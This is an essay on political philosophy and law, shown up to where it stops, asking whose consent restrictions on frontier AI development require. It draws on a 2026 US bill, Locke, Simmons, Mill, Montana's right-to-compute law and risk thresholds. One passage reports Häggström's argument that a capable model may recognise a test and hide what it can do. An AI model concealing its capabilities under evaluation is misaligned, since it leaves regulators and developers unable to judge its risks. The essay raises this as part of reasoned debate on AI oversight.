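# Must restrictions on AI development carry the consent of those restricted?

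## What is restricted, who is affected and what consent means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, using very large computing resources. Some leaders of those companies warn of catastrophe, and governments, campaigners and companies have proposed restrictions, meaning binding limits on building frontier AI. Such limits raise the question in political philosophy of who, if anyone, has to agree before a restriction may bind. It might be the developers, whom the restriction would stop, or the public, which bears the risks of the technology and would wait longer for its benefits. It is also possible that both have to agree, or that neither does.

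One such restriction reached the US Congress on 23 September 2026. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would immediately stop work on any AI system trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the stop would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department, in effect a licence, to build or sell such a system. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), firms would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

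The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) defines this as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, but it does not require the companies' consent. Casar told reporters that relying on voluntary commitments, with each firm setting its own tolerance for risk, is "not how this works in any other industry".

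### Training runs and the line in the law

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. In the first and largest part, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a collection that covers nearly the whole internet. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and reasons. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and 10^25 is ten trillion trillion operations. Few organisations can pay for that much computation. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and counted five to ten American firms at the frontier.

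Lawmakers like to base restrictions on compute because a developer can estimate it before a training run and a regulator can verify it afterwards. A high threshold also spares small companies, universities and individual researchers, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out. But compute is only a rough measure of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A Californian bill of that year, which set its threshold at 10^26 operations, would almost certainly not have covered it. A fixed threshold can also become too broad, because computation gets cheaper and more developers cross it every year.

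The threshold determines who is bound, and therefore whose consent is at issue. Sanders and Casar set theirs at a tenth of California's. A rule that legislators wrote with five companies in mind, perhaps after talking to all five, may some years later bind a university group that nobody consulted.

### From disclosure to bans

Proposed restrictions vary widely in how much they take away. A disclosure duty takes the least, because the developer gives up some secrecy but may still build what it likes. Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, starts at this level, as state laws in California and New York do. Any developer that trains a model above a compute threshold would have to be transparent with the government and report incidents to it from the first day, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. The largest developers, roughly five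 companies, would also have to retain a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously. Such an audit takes more from a developer than disclosure does, because outsiders examine its work.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would go further than audits. It would give federal officials access to frontier models for testing, but no power to block a release or order a repair, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. The White House already has a framework for testing before release, but companies may decline to take part, so it isn't a restriction. Under every arrangement so far, the developer still decides whether to go ahead, whereas a licence gives that decision to the state.

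A cap on training compute is stricter still, because no developer may exceed it, however good their application. Keep the Future Human proposes worldwide caps on the computation used to train models and on the computation used to run them. It also describes speed limits, which would stop a finished model from running faster than a set rate. Pacing instead limits how quickly capabilities grow from one system to the next, so that safety work can keep up. How restrictive either limit is depends almost entirely on where it is set, from a generous level that would hardly affect anybody to one near zero, which is a ban.

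Temporary bans stop a whole activity for a time, though that time may have no fixed end. An open letter of 2023, quoted by the Senate Legislative Counsel (2026) in the draft of another Sanders bill, asked every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories would not do so quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. One reason it gave, which bears directly on consent, was that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The bill itself, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (Sanders, 2026), would halt new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI.

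### Who has a stake

The restricted parties are those whom a restriction requires to do or stop doing something. The affected public is a far larger group, made up of everyone whose interests AI development, or a limit on it, could seriously help or harm. Philosophers dispute whether a decision should give a say to everyone it binds (the all-subjected principle) or everyone it affects (the all-affected principle). Members of each group also disagree among themselves about what they want.

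A company gives or withholds consent through its board or chief executive, and its staff may disagree. Cappelletti reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. They include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz said he was not speaking for his employer and that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". So a statement that "the developers" accept or reject a limit can describe a company's position without describing the views of many people who work there.

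Few independent and open-source developers train models with anywhere near 10^25 operations, so a licensing law would not directly restrict most of them. But many build on models that larger developers publish for anyone to download, and a law that stops the next such model would deprive them of it. A government restricts the companies on its territory, and is itself restricted when it joins a treaty. The Sanders–Casar bill would have the new department pursue international agreements to ban superintelligence. In the same week, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

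Restrictions on AI would also affect people they don't order to do anything. If the warnings are right, everyone is exposed to the risks. Many people, above all the sick, also stand to lose if AI comes later. Casar spoke of "medical breakthroughs" and stressed that his bill would leave most AI alone, which suggests he took this concern seriously. A patient whose treatment arrives three years late because of a pause is harmed by it and may die.

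These groups overlap. Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company votes and has a daughter with an incurable disease. A pause would stop the engineer's work and probably cut the value of her shares. It might delay a cure for her daughter, and it might save both of them from a disaster. Whether she says she consents may depend on which of these things she has in mind, and a group-by-group tally would count her several times.

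### What counts as consent

Actual consent is agreement that a person or body has given knowingly and freely. A company that signs a contract to stop training at a certain level has given actual consent, and so has a state that ratifies a treaty.

Tacit consent is agreement inferred from a person's conduct. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke held that nobody could come under political power without consenting, but he counted merely living in a country as consent. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) recounts the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's objection, made in the 1960s, that this makes consent meaningless because people who do not consent end up under the same laws as people who do. The objection applies to AI with little change. A firm does not obviously agree to a licensing law by keeping its offices open, and people do not obviously accept the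 risks of the next training run by using a chatbot.

Hypothetical consent is agreement people would give under stated conditions, such as full information, whether or not they have given it. The political philosopher John Rawls rested legitimate power on a constitution that reasonable citizens could be expected to endorse. The result then depends heavily on the conditions. If a fully informed and reasonable developer would accept a pause, the actual developer's refusal seems not to matter. A. John Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, distrusts this approach because he thinks it relies on the moral force of real choices while ignoring what anyone has chosen. He also suspects that the word "reasonable" builds in a hidden assumption, since Rawls counts people as reasonable partly because they are willing to reach political agreement, and someone who would rather stay out then looks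 unreasonable almost by definition.

Singh, a computer scientist, lists the usual conditions for actual consent, most of which concern information, freedom or competence. The person must communicate their consent, act without coercion, have true and complete beliefs about the matter, be of sound mind, pay attention, and meet any legal requirements, such as a minimum age. The party asking for consent must not dominate or mislead them.

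AI makes all of these conditions harder to meet. Information is scarce because even the developer has trouble telling what a model can do while it is still in training. Terms of service are a poor substitute for free and informed consent. Singh notes that people accept whatever terms a website offers, because the terms are complicated and not open to negotiation. A company may not be consenting freely if it accepts a limit only because legislators have threatened a worse one. Young children are not competent to consent to restrictions on AI, and people not yet born cannot be asked. Simmons allows, however, that a foolish agreement can still bind, provided the person was free and informed.

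Majority approval, consultation and compliance are often mistaken for consent. If 60 per cent of voters back a pause, the other 40 per cent have not agreed to it, and on Locke's view authority has to be established person by person. Some liberal philosophers accept a weaker standard, the actual consent of a majority combined with terms that everyone could reasonably accept, but this needs its own defence. Consultation is weaker still, because an agency can invite comments from every AI company and then ignore them. Compliance is weak evidence of agreement. Simmons lists habit, indoctrination and fear of punishment among its causes, along with the belief that the authority is rightful. If a laboratory halts a training run because its managers could go to prison, its compliance does not show that it agreed to the restriction.

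### Justified, legitimate and accepted

Simmons's main concern is the distinction between a state's justification and its legitimacy, which arguments about regulation easily blur. To justify a state is to show that it is morally acceptable and more advantageous than having no state. A state is legitimate if it has the right to impose duties on particular people, to have them obey, and to coerce them if they don't. He compares the state to a business. An insurance company may be efficient, charitable and good to have around, but it has no right to bill someone who never took out a policy. Following Locke, Simmons holds that only dealings with a person, such as her consent, can create such a right over her.

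He was writing about whole states, but the distinction also applies to single rules. A cap on training compute might be justified because it would prevent a disaster while doing little harm, yet be imposed by a body with no right to do so, such as five companies that agree among themselves to shut out a sixth. A legislature with the right to regulate AI can also pass a foolish law.

Kantian philosophers think the two questions are much more closely related. Kant argued that people cannot securely enjoy their rights outside a state with coercive law, so everyone has a duty to enter one, and the state's necessity is enough to give it authority. Simmons answers that a person who respects other people's rights does them no real injury by declining to join. That answer is plausible for a hermit but much less so for a frontier developer, because people disagree about whether the developer's work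 injures or endangers others. Simmons himself holds that everyone has a duty not to harm others directly, whether or not they consent to it, so even his demanding view allows some restrictions on people who have not agreed to them.

Legitimacy also differs from perceived legitimacy, the belief among those governed that a rule or authority is rightful. Most social scientists, following the German sociologist Max Weber, use the word in this second sense. They have good reason to, since surveys can measure the belief and it helps explain why people obey. But Simmons points out that if legitimacy were only this belief, a government could acquire the right to rule by indoctrinating its subjects. Unpopularity also doesn't cancel a right that an authority has. An advertising campaign by AI companies could turn the public against a licensing law, but that wouldn't change whether Congress had the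 right to pass it.

Four positions on restricting frontier AI differ on whose consent, if anyone's, is needed. The first is that a restriction may bind only developers who have agreed to it, because people who have wronged nobody are entitled to decide what to build. The second is that developers who endanger others have no veto, because stopping someone from imposing a risk doesn't require their agreement. The third is that the affected public should decide, because it has to live with the result either way. The fourth is that a sound restriction needs no one's support, because it is justified by the harm it prevents, weighed against its drawbacks.

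## The case that developers must agree to be restricted

The view that nobody may restrict a developer without its agreement goes back to John Locke. His *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) starts from people living without a government. Locke thought such people free to act and use their possessions as they like, "without asking leave, or depending upon the will of any other man". He held that nobody is born with authority over anyone else, and that a person comes under political power, which includes the right to make laws and punish those who break them, only by agreeing to join a community.

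Locke thought a law of nature limited this freedom. Anyone could discover this law by reasoning, and it forbade harming another person's life, health, liberty or possessions. Even where there is no government, he thought, anyone may restrain a person who breaks this law, and doesn't need the offender's consent. So the Lockean case for requiring developers' consent covers only developers who have wronged nobody.

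### From Locke to a training run

Locke held that people own their labour and come to own things by working on them. A company that trains a model pays engineers who chose the job, buys or rents its chips, and pays for its electricity, all through voluntary dealings. A restriction, however, is backed by force, which in the Sanders–Casar bill means prison. Threatening peaceful people with prison is normally wrong, so whoever does it needs a warrant, meaning something that makes it permissible in this case. For a Lockean, the warrant must be either that the developer has violated somebody's rights or that the developer has agreed to the restriction.

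Wanting to restrict a developer does not give a majority the right to do so. Suppose a man dislikes what his neighbour is building on her computer. He has no right to lock her up for it, and two neighbours have no such right either. It's hard to see how a thousand neighbours, or a hundred million, could gain that right. People can vote on what to do with things they own together, but they did not own her work before the vote. If she has neither harmed anyone nor agreed to the rule, a legislature that stops her wrongs her, even if the rule is wise.

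The argument is most persuasive when applied to a careful company under a licensing law. Such a law stops everyone until they have permission, including a company whose model would never have hurt anybody.

Two of the steps are open to doubt. A model learns from text by millions of people, most of whom never agreed to this use of their work, so the result may not come only from the company's own labour and property. A defender can reply that learning from a public page takes nothing from its author. It is also disputed whether training a frontier model respects other people's rights, and even Robert Nozick, the best-known modern libertarian in Locke's tradition, allowed bans on some very risky activities.

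Locke would not have given developers a veto over each new law. He thought that people consent once, to forming a community, and that its majority may then decide for all of them. The reading guide in Justice Harvard's *This Land Is Your Land*, from a Harvard course on political philosophy, points out that Locke let governments tax people's property and send them to die in war. Anyone who wants to derive a veto from Locke has to add a claim, such as that today's developers never gave the original consent, which is roughly Simmons's position, or that people keep some rights which no majority may override. American legislators and lawyers have mostly argued from rights.

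### The right to compute

In 2025 Montana became the first jurisdiction in the world to enact a "right to compute", according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which argues for such laws. In the *Right to Compute Act* (2025), Montana's legislators found that the rights to property and free expression in the state's constitution include a fundamental right to own and use computational resources, which they defined to cover hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning.

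Under the Act, if a state or local government restricts the lawful use of such resources in a way that infringes people's rights to property and expression, the restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The interest must be "of the highest order in protecting the public", and there must be no less restrictive way to achieve it. This standard is close to strict scrutiny, which American courts apply to laws that burden fundamental rights and which governments often fail.

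The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts model laws for the states, has a template with much the same wording, the *Right to Compute Act*. According to a commentary in ALEC's *Communications and Technology*, the act would move the burden of proof from the citizen to the government, which would have to justify a new rule before it took effect.

That burden is heavy, but a government can meet it without anyone's agreement. Suppose Montana capped training compute and proved in court that models above the cap could help almost anyone start an epidemic, and that no audit would prevent this. The cap would stand even if every developer in the state objected. A cap would probably be harder to defend than an audit, though, because it would also stop harmless models.

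A lawsuit in Missoula may show how a court applies the test. Fairbanks (2026) reported in *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions* that CubCloud AI, a local company, sued the city on 4 November over a zoning change that blocks data centre development within city limits. The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian group that represents the company, argues that the city has no compelling interest and that a blanket rule is not narrowly tailored to problems such as noise, light and pollution. This argument does not depend on whether CubCloud agreed to the ordinance. Since the Act lists preventing nuisances from data centres as a compelling interest, the outcome may depend on how broad the ban is.

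The Act also limits what local majorities can do. When Quantica Infrastructure proposed a 5,000-acre data centre in Broadview, residents worried about water and energy prices. Vanderby (2026) reported in *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* that more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require two-thirds of county voters to approve any data centre. But county officials weren't sure they could lawfully regulate the project. "We don't know what we have the power to do," said Mark Morse, who chairs the county commission. A Lockean might see nothing wrong here, since 7,000 signatures give nobody a right over somebody else's land. But the signers were concerned about their own water and electricity bills, and they hadn't agreed to the data centre either.

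Montana's Act does not affect federal law, so it would not block the Sanders–Casar bill, and a later Montana legislature could repeal it. Legislators in other states have had little success copying it. The Local Solutions Support Center, which tracks state laws that override local ones, counted five such bills in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, some with identical passages, in *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI*. One of New Hampshire's two bills failed, and the other went to further study in 2026 without becoming law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*. The Ohio Legislature's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* got as far as a House committee.

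Property owners can also ask for money when a government restricts them. K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) describes a federal lawsuit that seeks $100 million over a moratorium on data centres in Hill County, Texas. The plaintiffs argue in part that the moratorium is a taking of property, for which the US Constitution requires compensation. An owner who wins on that ground gets paid, but the government may still impose the restriction without the owner's agreement.

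### Speech, fair procedure and licences

Unlike Montana's Act, the US Constitution binds Congress. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examined how courts might treat a law requiring developers to get government approval before training or releasing a model. They favour restricting dangerous AI and wanted to know which restrictions would survive a legal challenge.

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens, as when a printer needs an official's approval to publish a pamphlet. A developer could argue that code is speech and that requiring a licence to develop a model is therefore a prior restraint.

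Something like this argument succeeded in the 1990s, in *Bernstein v. US Department of State*. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project. Arms export rules required a licence for such software, and he complained that they stopped him from teaching or publishing it freely. A district court agreed that his software was protected speech. On Mark and Scher's reading, the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the version of a program that instructs a machine and communicates nothing to a human reader. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the law is still unsettled.

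Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, the numbers that training produces. Even if a court treated developing models as speech, they expect a licensing law to survive as long as its procedures adequately protect applicants. Secrecy rules would be harder to defend in court. If the government classified AI research, as it does sensitive nuclear research, a court would presume this unconstitutional unless the research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

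Developers could also appeal to due process. The Constitution forbids the government to deprive anyone of liberty or property without it, and courts have recognised two kinds. Substantive due process largely prevents the government from restricting some liberties, but Mark and Scher do not expect it to block AI regulation. Procedural due process requires a fair procedure, such as notice and a chance to be heard, before officials take away something to which a person is entitled. It could matter if a law entitled a developer to a licence on certain conditions and officials then refused one arbitrarily. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to specify what an AI laboratory is entitled to, and from what point. But once a company has had a fair hearing and lost, procedural due process does not require its consent to the restriction.

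Some early opposition to licensing had little to do with developers' rights. In July 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. It attacked a white paper on regulating frontier AI, many of whose authors had connections to OpenAI and Google. Howard argued that a model is a mathematical function and does no harm until somebody uses it. He concluded that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity" and that governments should regulate uses instead. He also feared that licensing would keep the most powerful models in the hands of a few companies, while an undemocratic board decided who could join them.

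The claim about development is less convincing now than when it was made, because it depends on a clear distinction between building a model and using it. Frontier companies now use their models internally, including to build the next ones, so a model can be in use before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

Howard's worry about power is still a good one, and it's awkward for the consent view. He was suspicious in 2023 partly because people connected to the largest developers were asking for licensing. A law that keeps newcomers out could have the consent of every company at the frontier and still wrong the newcomers, whom nobody asked.

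### Consent in exchange for something

A government that wants developers' actual consent can offer them something for it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed that government authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify that a developer had met a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from tort liability (the duty to pay damages for injuring someone) when a customer misused their model. For example, if a criminal used a certified company's model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital could not normally recover its losses from the company.

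Several private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, with safeguards to stop them from competing to be the most lenient. Ball preferred this to a central regulator, which he thought would adapt too slowly. The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* describes a more modest exchange in some state bills, which would presume a company not liable if it voluntarily adopted measures such as a risk-management programme.

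Ball thinks that free societies have a legitimate interest in limiting catastrophic misuse of new technologies, and he doesn't argue that developers have a right to refuse regulation. But his scheme should satisfy people who believe in such a right, since a developer that stays out takes on no new duty. The drawback is that the scheme does little about a reckless developer that declines to join, beyond leaving it open to lawsuits.

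It also raises a problem about the consent of people other than developers. The government has given away the hospital's right to sue in order to get the company's signature. Locke would probably have objected, because he held that a ruler may pardon a crime but only the injured person may waive the compensation owed for it. Ball's defenders could answer that a careful company owes the hospital nothing for what a criminal did, so the hospital has lost only a claim it should never have had.

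By one common test, a proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves people worse off than they had a right to be, and an offer if it doesn't. A developer that turns down Ball's certificate keeps the liability it already had, so his scheme is an offer. But a legislature could first make developers pay for every harm that any user caused, however careful the developers had been, and then offer relief to those who joined. The certificate and the protection would be the same, but companies would be signing up to escape a penalty. This would be extortion only if the penalty was unfair. If developers ought to pay for that damage anyway, the legislature would be offering to excuse them from a fair obligation.

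Companies can also pressure each other. If insurers and large customers began to insist on a certificate, the last company without one might have no practical choice but to get it. Most Lockeans would still call its agreement free, because insurers and customers have a right to choose whom they deal with. Agreement is harder to call free when a company joins a voluntary scheme, such as the White House's framework for testing models, expecting a harsher law if it refuses.

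### If every law needed consent

An obvious objection to the consent view is that it implies nearly all law is wrong. Bakers must allow hygiene inspections, and drug companies must get a regulator's approval before selling a new medicine, whether or not they agree to these rules. If a licensing law wrongs an unwilling AI developer, these rules presumably wrong unwilling bakers and drug companies too.

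If a business tacitly consents to every law of a place by hiring staff, signing leases and using the courts there, its consent can't be used to tell rightful restrictions from wrongful ones. A developer would have agreed to a licensing law, but also to the confiscation of its business and to a rule that only the governor's friends may train models. Tacit consent is more plausible for companies than for people, since a company can move its headquarters without having to leave a family or a language behind. But a consent theorist who uses it to justify hygiene inspections must also give up the objection to AI licences.

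Companies also differ from Locke's free individuals because the law creates them. A corporate charter makes the company a legal person separate from its owners, and usually limits the owners' losses to what they invested. Nobody has these privileges by nature, so a state can attach conditions to them, which founders accept when they take the charter. In 1819 the US Supreme Court held that the charter of Dartmouth College was a contract, which New Hampshire could not rewrite without the college's consent. States then began to reserve a power to amend the charters they granted. A modern American company has therefore agreed, at least formally, that the state may change some of its terms.

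It is less clear how much this justifies. The reserved power concerns the company's own legal form, and it would be odd if engineers and investors gave up all their other rights by incorporating. Montana's legislators wrote of "citizens' fundamental rights", and CubCloud, a company, is now relying on their Act. If five engineers may train a model as ordinary partners, the state needs some further reason to forbid it once they incorporate. But without limited liability, partners would risk their own homes and struggle to raise the money for a frontier system. A state could deny limited liability to unlicensed frontier developers, which would only withhold a privilege and might be enough to stop most of them.

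Simmons accepts that nearly all law lacks the consent it would need. He is a philosophical anarchist, which means he thinks existing states have no right to rule most of their subjects, because so few have really consented. He doesn't conclude that people should ignore the law or overthrow their governments. A state without that right can still deserve support, and its officials may stop people from harming others, just as anyone else may.

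Simmons's position is consistent, but it supports AI companies' objection to a licensing law no more than it supports a baker's objection to hygiene inspections. If a society continues to inspect bakeries without the bakers' consent, his argument gives it no reason to treat AI developers more leniently. Someone who opposes only the AI licence needs an argument about AI in particular, such as the value of what a licence would delay, rather than one about consent.

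Simmons's view still protects some developers. A careful company that trains a safe model without a licence has broken the law but endangered nobody, and on his view officials would wrong it by punishing it for the missing licence. They could rightly stop a company whose training run did endanger people. But officials may be unable to tell the two companies apart beforehand, and both will claim to be the careful one. Locke granted that people should not be judges in their own cases, because self-love makes them partial, and he thought government was the proper remedy. A developer that could veto its own restriction would be judging whether its own model is safe enough for everybody else.

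## The case that endangering others removes the need for agreement

Even on Locke's view, a developer may refuse a restriction only as long as the developer wrongs nobody. The liberal philosopher John Stuart Mill set a similar limit without relying on natural rights or an original agreement. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued for what philosophers call the harm principle, that society may use power over a person against his will only "to prevent harm to others". Mill thought that a person's own good was never a sufficient reason to force him, though others could argue or plead with him. But if he endangers other people, they may stop him whether or not he agrees.

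A rule against endangering others would fail if the people it restrains could veto it. If a man is firing a rifle across a playground, the children's safety can't depend on persuading him to stop. The argument about AI has the same form. Society may stop a person from seriously endangering others, whether or not he agrees. Training or running a powerful enough AI model seriously endangers others, so society may stop the developer without his agreement. Almost everyone, including Lockeans, accepts the first premise. The dispute is about whether frontier AI is that dangerous.

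Mill thought a "definite risk of damage" to one person or to the public was enough to take a case out of the province of liberty, even without actual damage. He contrasted this with "merely contingent" injury, as when someone neglects himself and becomes less useful to society, which he thought society should tolerate for the sake of freedom. A company whose model might help somebody start an epidemic is clearly doing something worse than self-neglect. Still, the company could fairly ask what makes the risk definite when experts disagree about whether it exists.

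Mill also gave companies little basis for appealing to liberty. He regarded trade as a social act, because selling to the public affects other people's interests. He favoured free trade because he thought it produced cheaper and better goods, and he considered it undeniable that society could in principle make employers protect workers in dangerous jobs. On this view, an AI company that objects to a safety rule has to show that the rule does more harm than good. Its customers have a better claim, because Mill thought that a law making a product impossible to obtain could violate the buyer's liberty. A ban on superintelligence would therefore have to be justified to people who wanted to use it.

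Mill added that harm doesn't always justify interference. Someone who wins a job harms the other applicants, and society rightly lets him. For the same reason, the harm principle wouldn't help a translator who loses her work to a chatbot. Mill also warned that governments easily abuse the power to prevent crimes before they happen, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier. That warning applies well to AI. A general-purpose model can help with nearly anything, so an official who wanted to control it could always find a danger to cite.

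### Whose consent is missing

Mill treated risks to oneself differently. If a man knows a bridge may be unsafe and still wants to cross, *On Liberty* allows others to warn him but not to stop him, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger, a judgement he can't make for other people.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, begins with a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge that is starting to lift. He asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane family would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He grants that the cases differ. Nobody knows the probability of disaster from a new model, and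 the model might do far more good than saving five minutes, but it also puts eight billion lives at risk instead of four. Another difference is that the taxi driver asked the people he would endanger.

OpenAI released GPT-5 the next day, and no catastrophe followed. That is some evidence that the model was safe, but it is a weak defence of the decision, because the taxi would also get across 99 times in 100.

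Tristan Harris, a long-standing critic of technology companies, has made the same complaint. A February 2026 *Crossed Wires* column in the Daily Maverick quotes him as saying that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". Harris claimed that the leaders of the top laboratories believe there is a 20 per cent chance of human extinction and are willing to take the bet. This is his account of their views, but Häggström cites a 2023 public statement in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent. Amodei, at least, can hardly claim to have been unaware of the danger.

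### Which act needs permission

Both sides appeal to consent. The developer says nobody may stop its work without its agreement, and its critics say nobody may endanger the public without the public's agreement. If consent must be unanimous, the first rule lets a single company keep building by refusing a restriction, while the second lets a single objector anywhere stop every AI company in the world.

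A two-thirds rule is less demanding but has the same problem. Suppose that 55 per cent of people want to stop a training run and 45 per cent want it to go ahead. If a restriction needs two-thirds support, the run goes ahead. If the run itself needs two-thirds support, it stops, even though nobody has changed their mind. Apart from ties, only a simple majority rule gives the same result either way, and the case for it has to rest on something other than each person's consent.

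A consent rule cannot settle the matter until someone shows which act needs permission. This is easy in surgery, where the surgeon needs the patient's agreement to operate and the patient doesn't need the surgeon's agreement to refuse, because it is her body. With AI, the company owns the chips, but what it does with them may endanger other people's lives. If the model is safe, a restriction intrudes on the company's use of its own property, but if the model is dangerous, the company is intruding on everyone else. Whose consent is needed therefore depends on how dangerous the model is, and people disagree about that.

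When nobody knows how dangerous something is, whether it is allowed often depends on who bears the burden of proof. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that a model's risk is small before they deploy it. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) agree in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, and borrow an argument from Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice. In a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests, he reasoned that the party causing a danger often holds most of the information about it. AI companies, similarly, know much more about their unreleased models than any regulator does. But most states have not accepted that the burden should be reversed in this way. In 2010 the Court held, in a dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay, that a precautionary approach does not automatically reverse the burden of proof.

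It's also unclear whether a developer could meet that burden. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will face, and that a capable model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. Testing a model also requires the company to run it internally, which may already be dangerous. If he is right, requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban for now. Supporters of a ban may be happy with that, but anyone who wants licences that a company could obtain has to say what evidence would be good enough.

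### How much danger is too much

Suppose a training run has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths (the number who would die multiplied by the probability) is 82 million, roughly as many as the Second World War killed.

The run carries a 1 in 100 risk of death for any one person. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets a limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year for members of the public whom others endanger for society's benefit. A 1 in 100 risk is 100 times as high. HSE normally treats a risk above the limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, though it allows for exceptional reasons and describes its figures as guidelines. In 2025, HSE said it was moving this framework to new web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

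The comparison is a bit unfair to the AI company, because HSE's limit is annual and the training run happens once. If the danger from the run were spread over ten years, the risk would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, still ten times the limit. But HSE derived the limit from the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries do far better. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year.

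HSE also puts the ordinary risk of dying at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so for one person the training run would be about as dangerous as an average year of being alive. This is a weak defence of the company, because nobody imposes old age on anyone, and when people die in the ordinary way, others are left to carry on. HSE has a separate limit for accidents at major industrial sites that could kill 50 or more people, which it considers intolerable if they are likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. Extending that limit to 8.2 billion deaths, while keeping the expected deaths per year the same, would make the highest tolerable risk about 1 in 820 billion a year. A limit designed for chemical plants can't sensibly be extended that far, because neither an AI company nor anyone else could show that their work was that safe. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some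 tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War.

A lower probability changes the answer a good deal. At 1 in 10,000, the individual risk equals HSE's yearly limit, but the expected deaths are still 820,000. At one in a million, HSE would regard the individual risk as broadly acceptable, and the expected deaths would be 8,200. Häggström, who makes nearly the same calculation, calls this "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He doesn't think the calculation settles the question, because philosophers still disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms.

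Disagreement about the probability does not remove the risk. A regulator who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the pessimists are right about the 1 per cent risk, and a 90 per cent chance that there is no risk, should put the overall risk at 1 in 1,000. To bring it down to 1 in 10,000, she would have to be 99 per cent sure that the pessimists are wrong, which is a lot of confidence to have about a technology whose makers often can't predict what it will be able to do.

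But somebody has to choose these numbers without accident records to base them on, so a person who wants a ban can pick a high one. HSE reports the criticism that strict individual limits lead regulators to plan for worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality. HSE itself constructs credible scenarios. It does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is none, although it gives some weight to a thorough search that keeps finding nothing. This approach seems about right for AI too, because it would let a regulator act on a plausible account of how a model could cause a disaster, but not on an implausible one just because everyone dies in it.

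Some people would accept a much higher risk than HSE does. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept in exchange for AI's benefits, and put his own at 2 per cent. He argued that humanity faces many other threats and that AI might save it from them. Häggström replies that such a figure can't apply to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be about 49 per cent.

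Aaronson may accept a 2 per cent risk to his own life, but extinction would kill everyone, so he can't take that risk without imposing it on his neighbours, including any who would accept only one in a million. HSE's limits don't fully solve this, since nobody asks each person exposed whether they agree. The limits go back to 1986, when Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, asked for guidelines on tolerable risk. As HSE recounts, he thought that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". That is a reason to consult people, and perhaps to let them vote, but it doesn't give each of them a veto.

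### Nozick on banning risks

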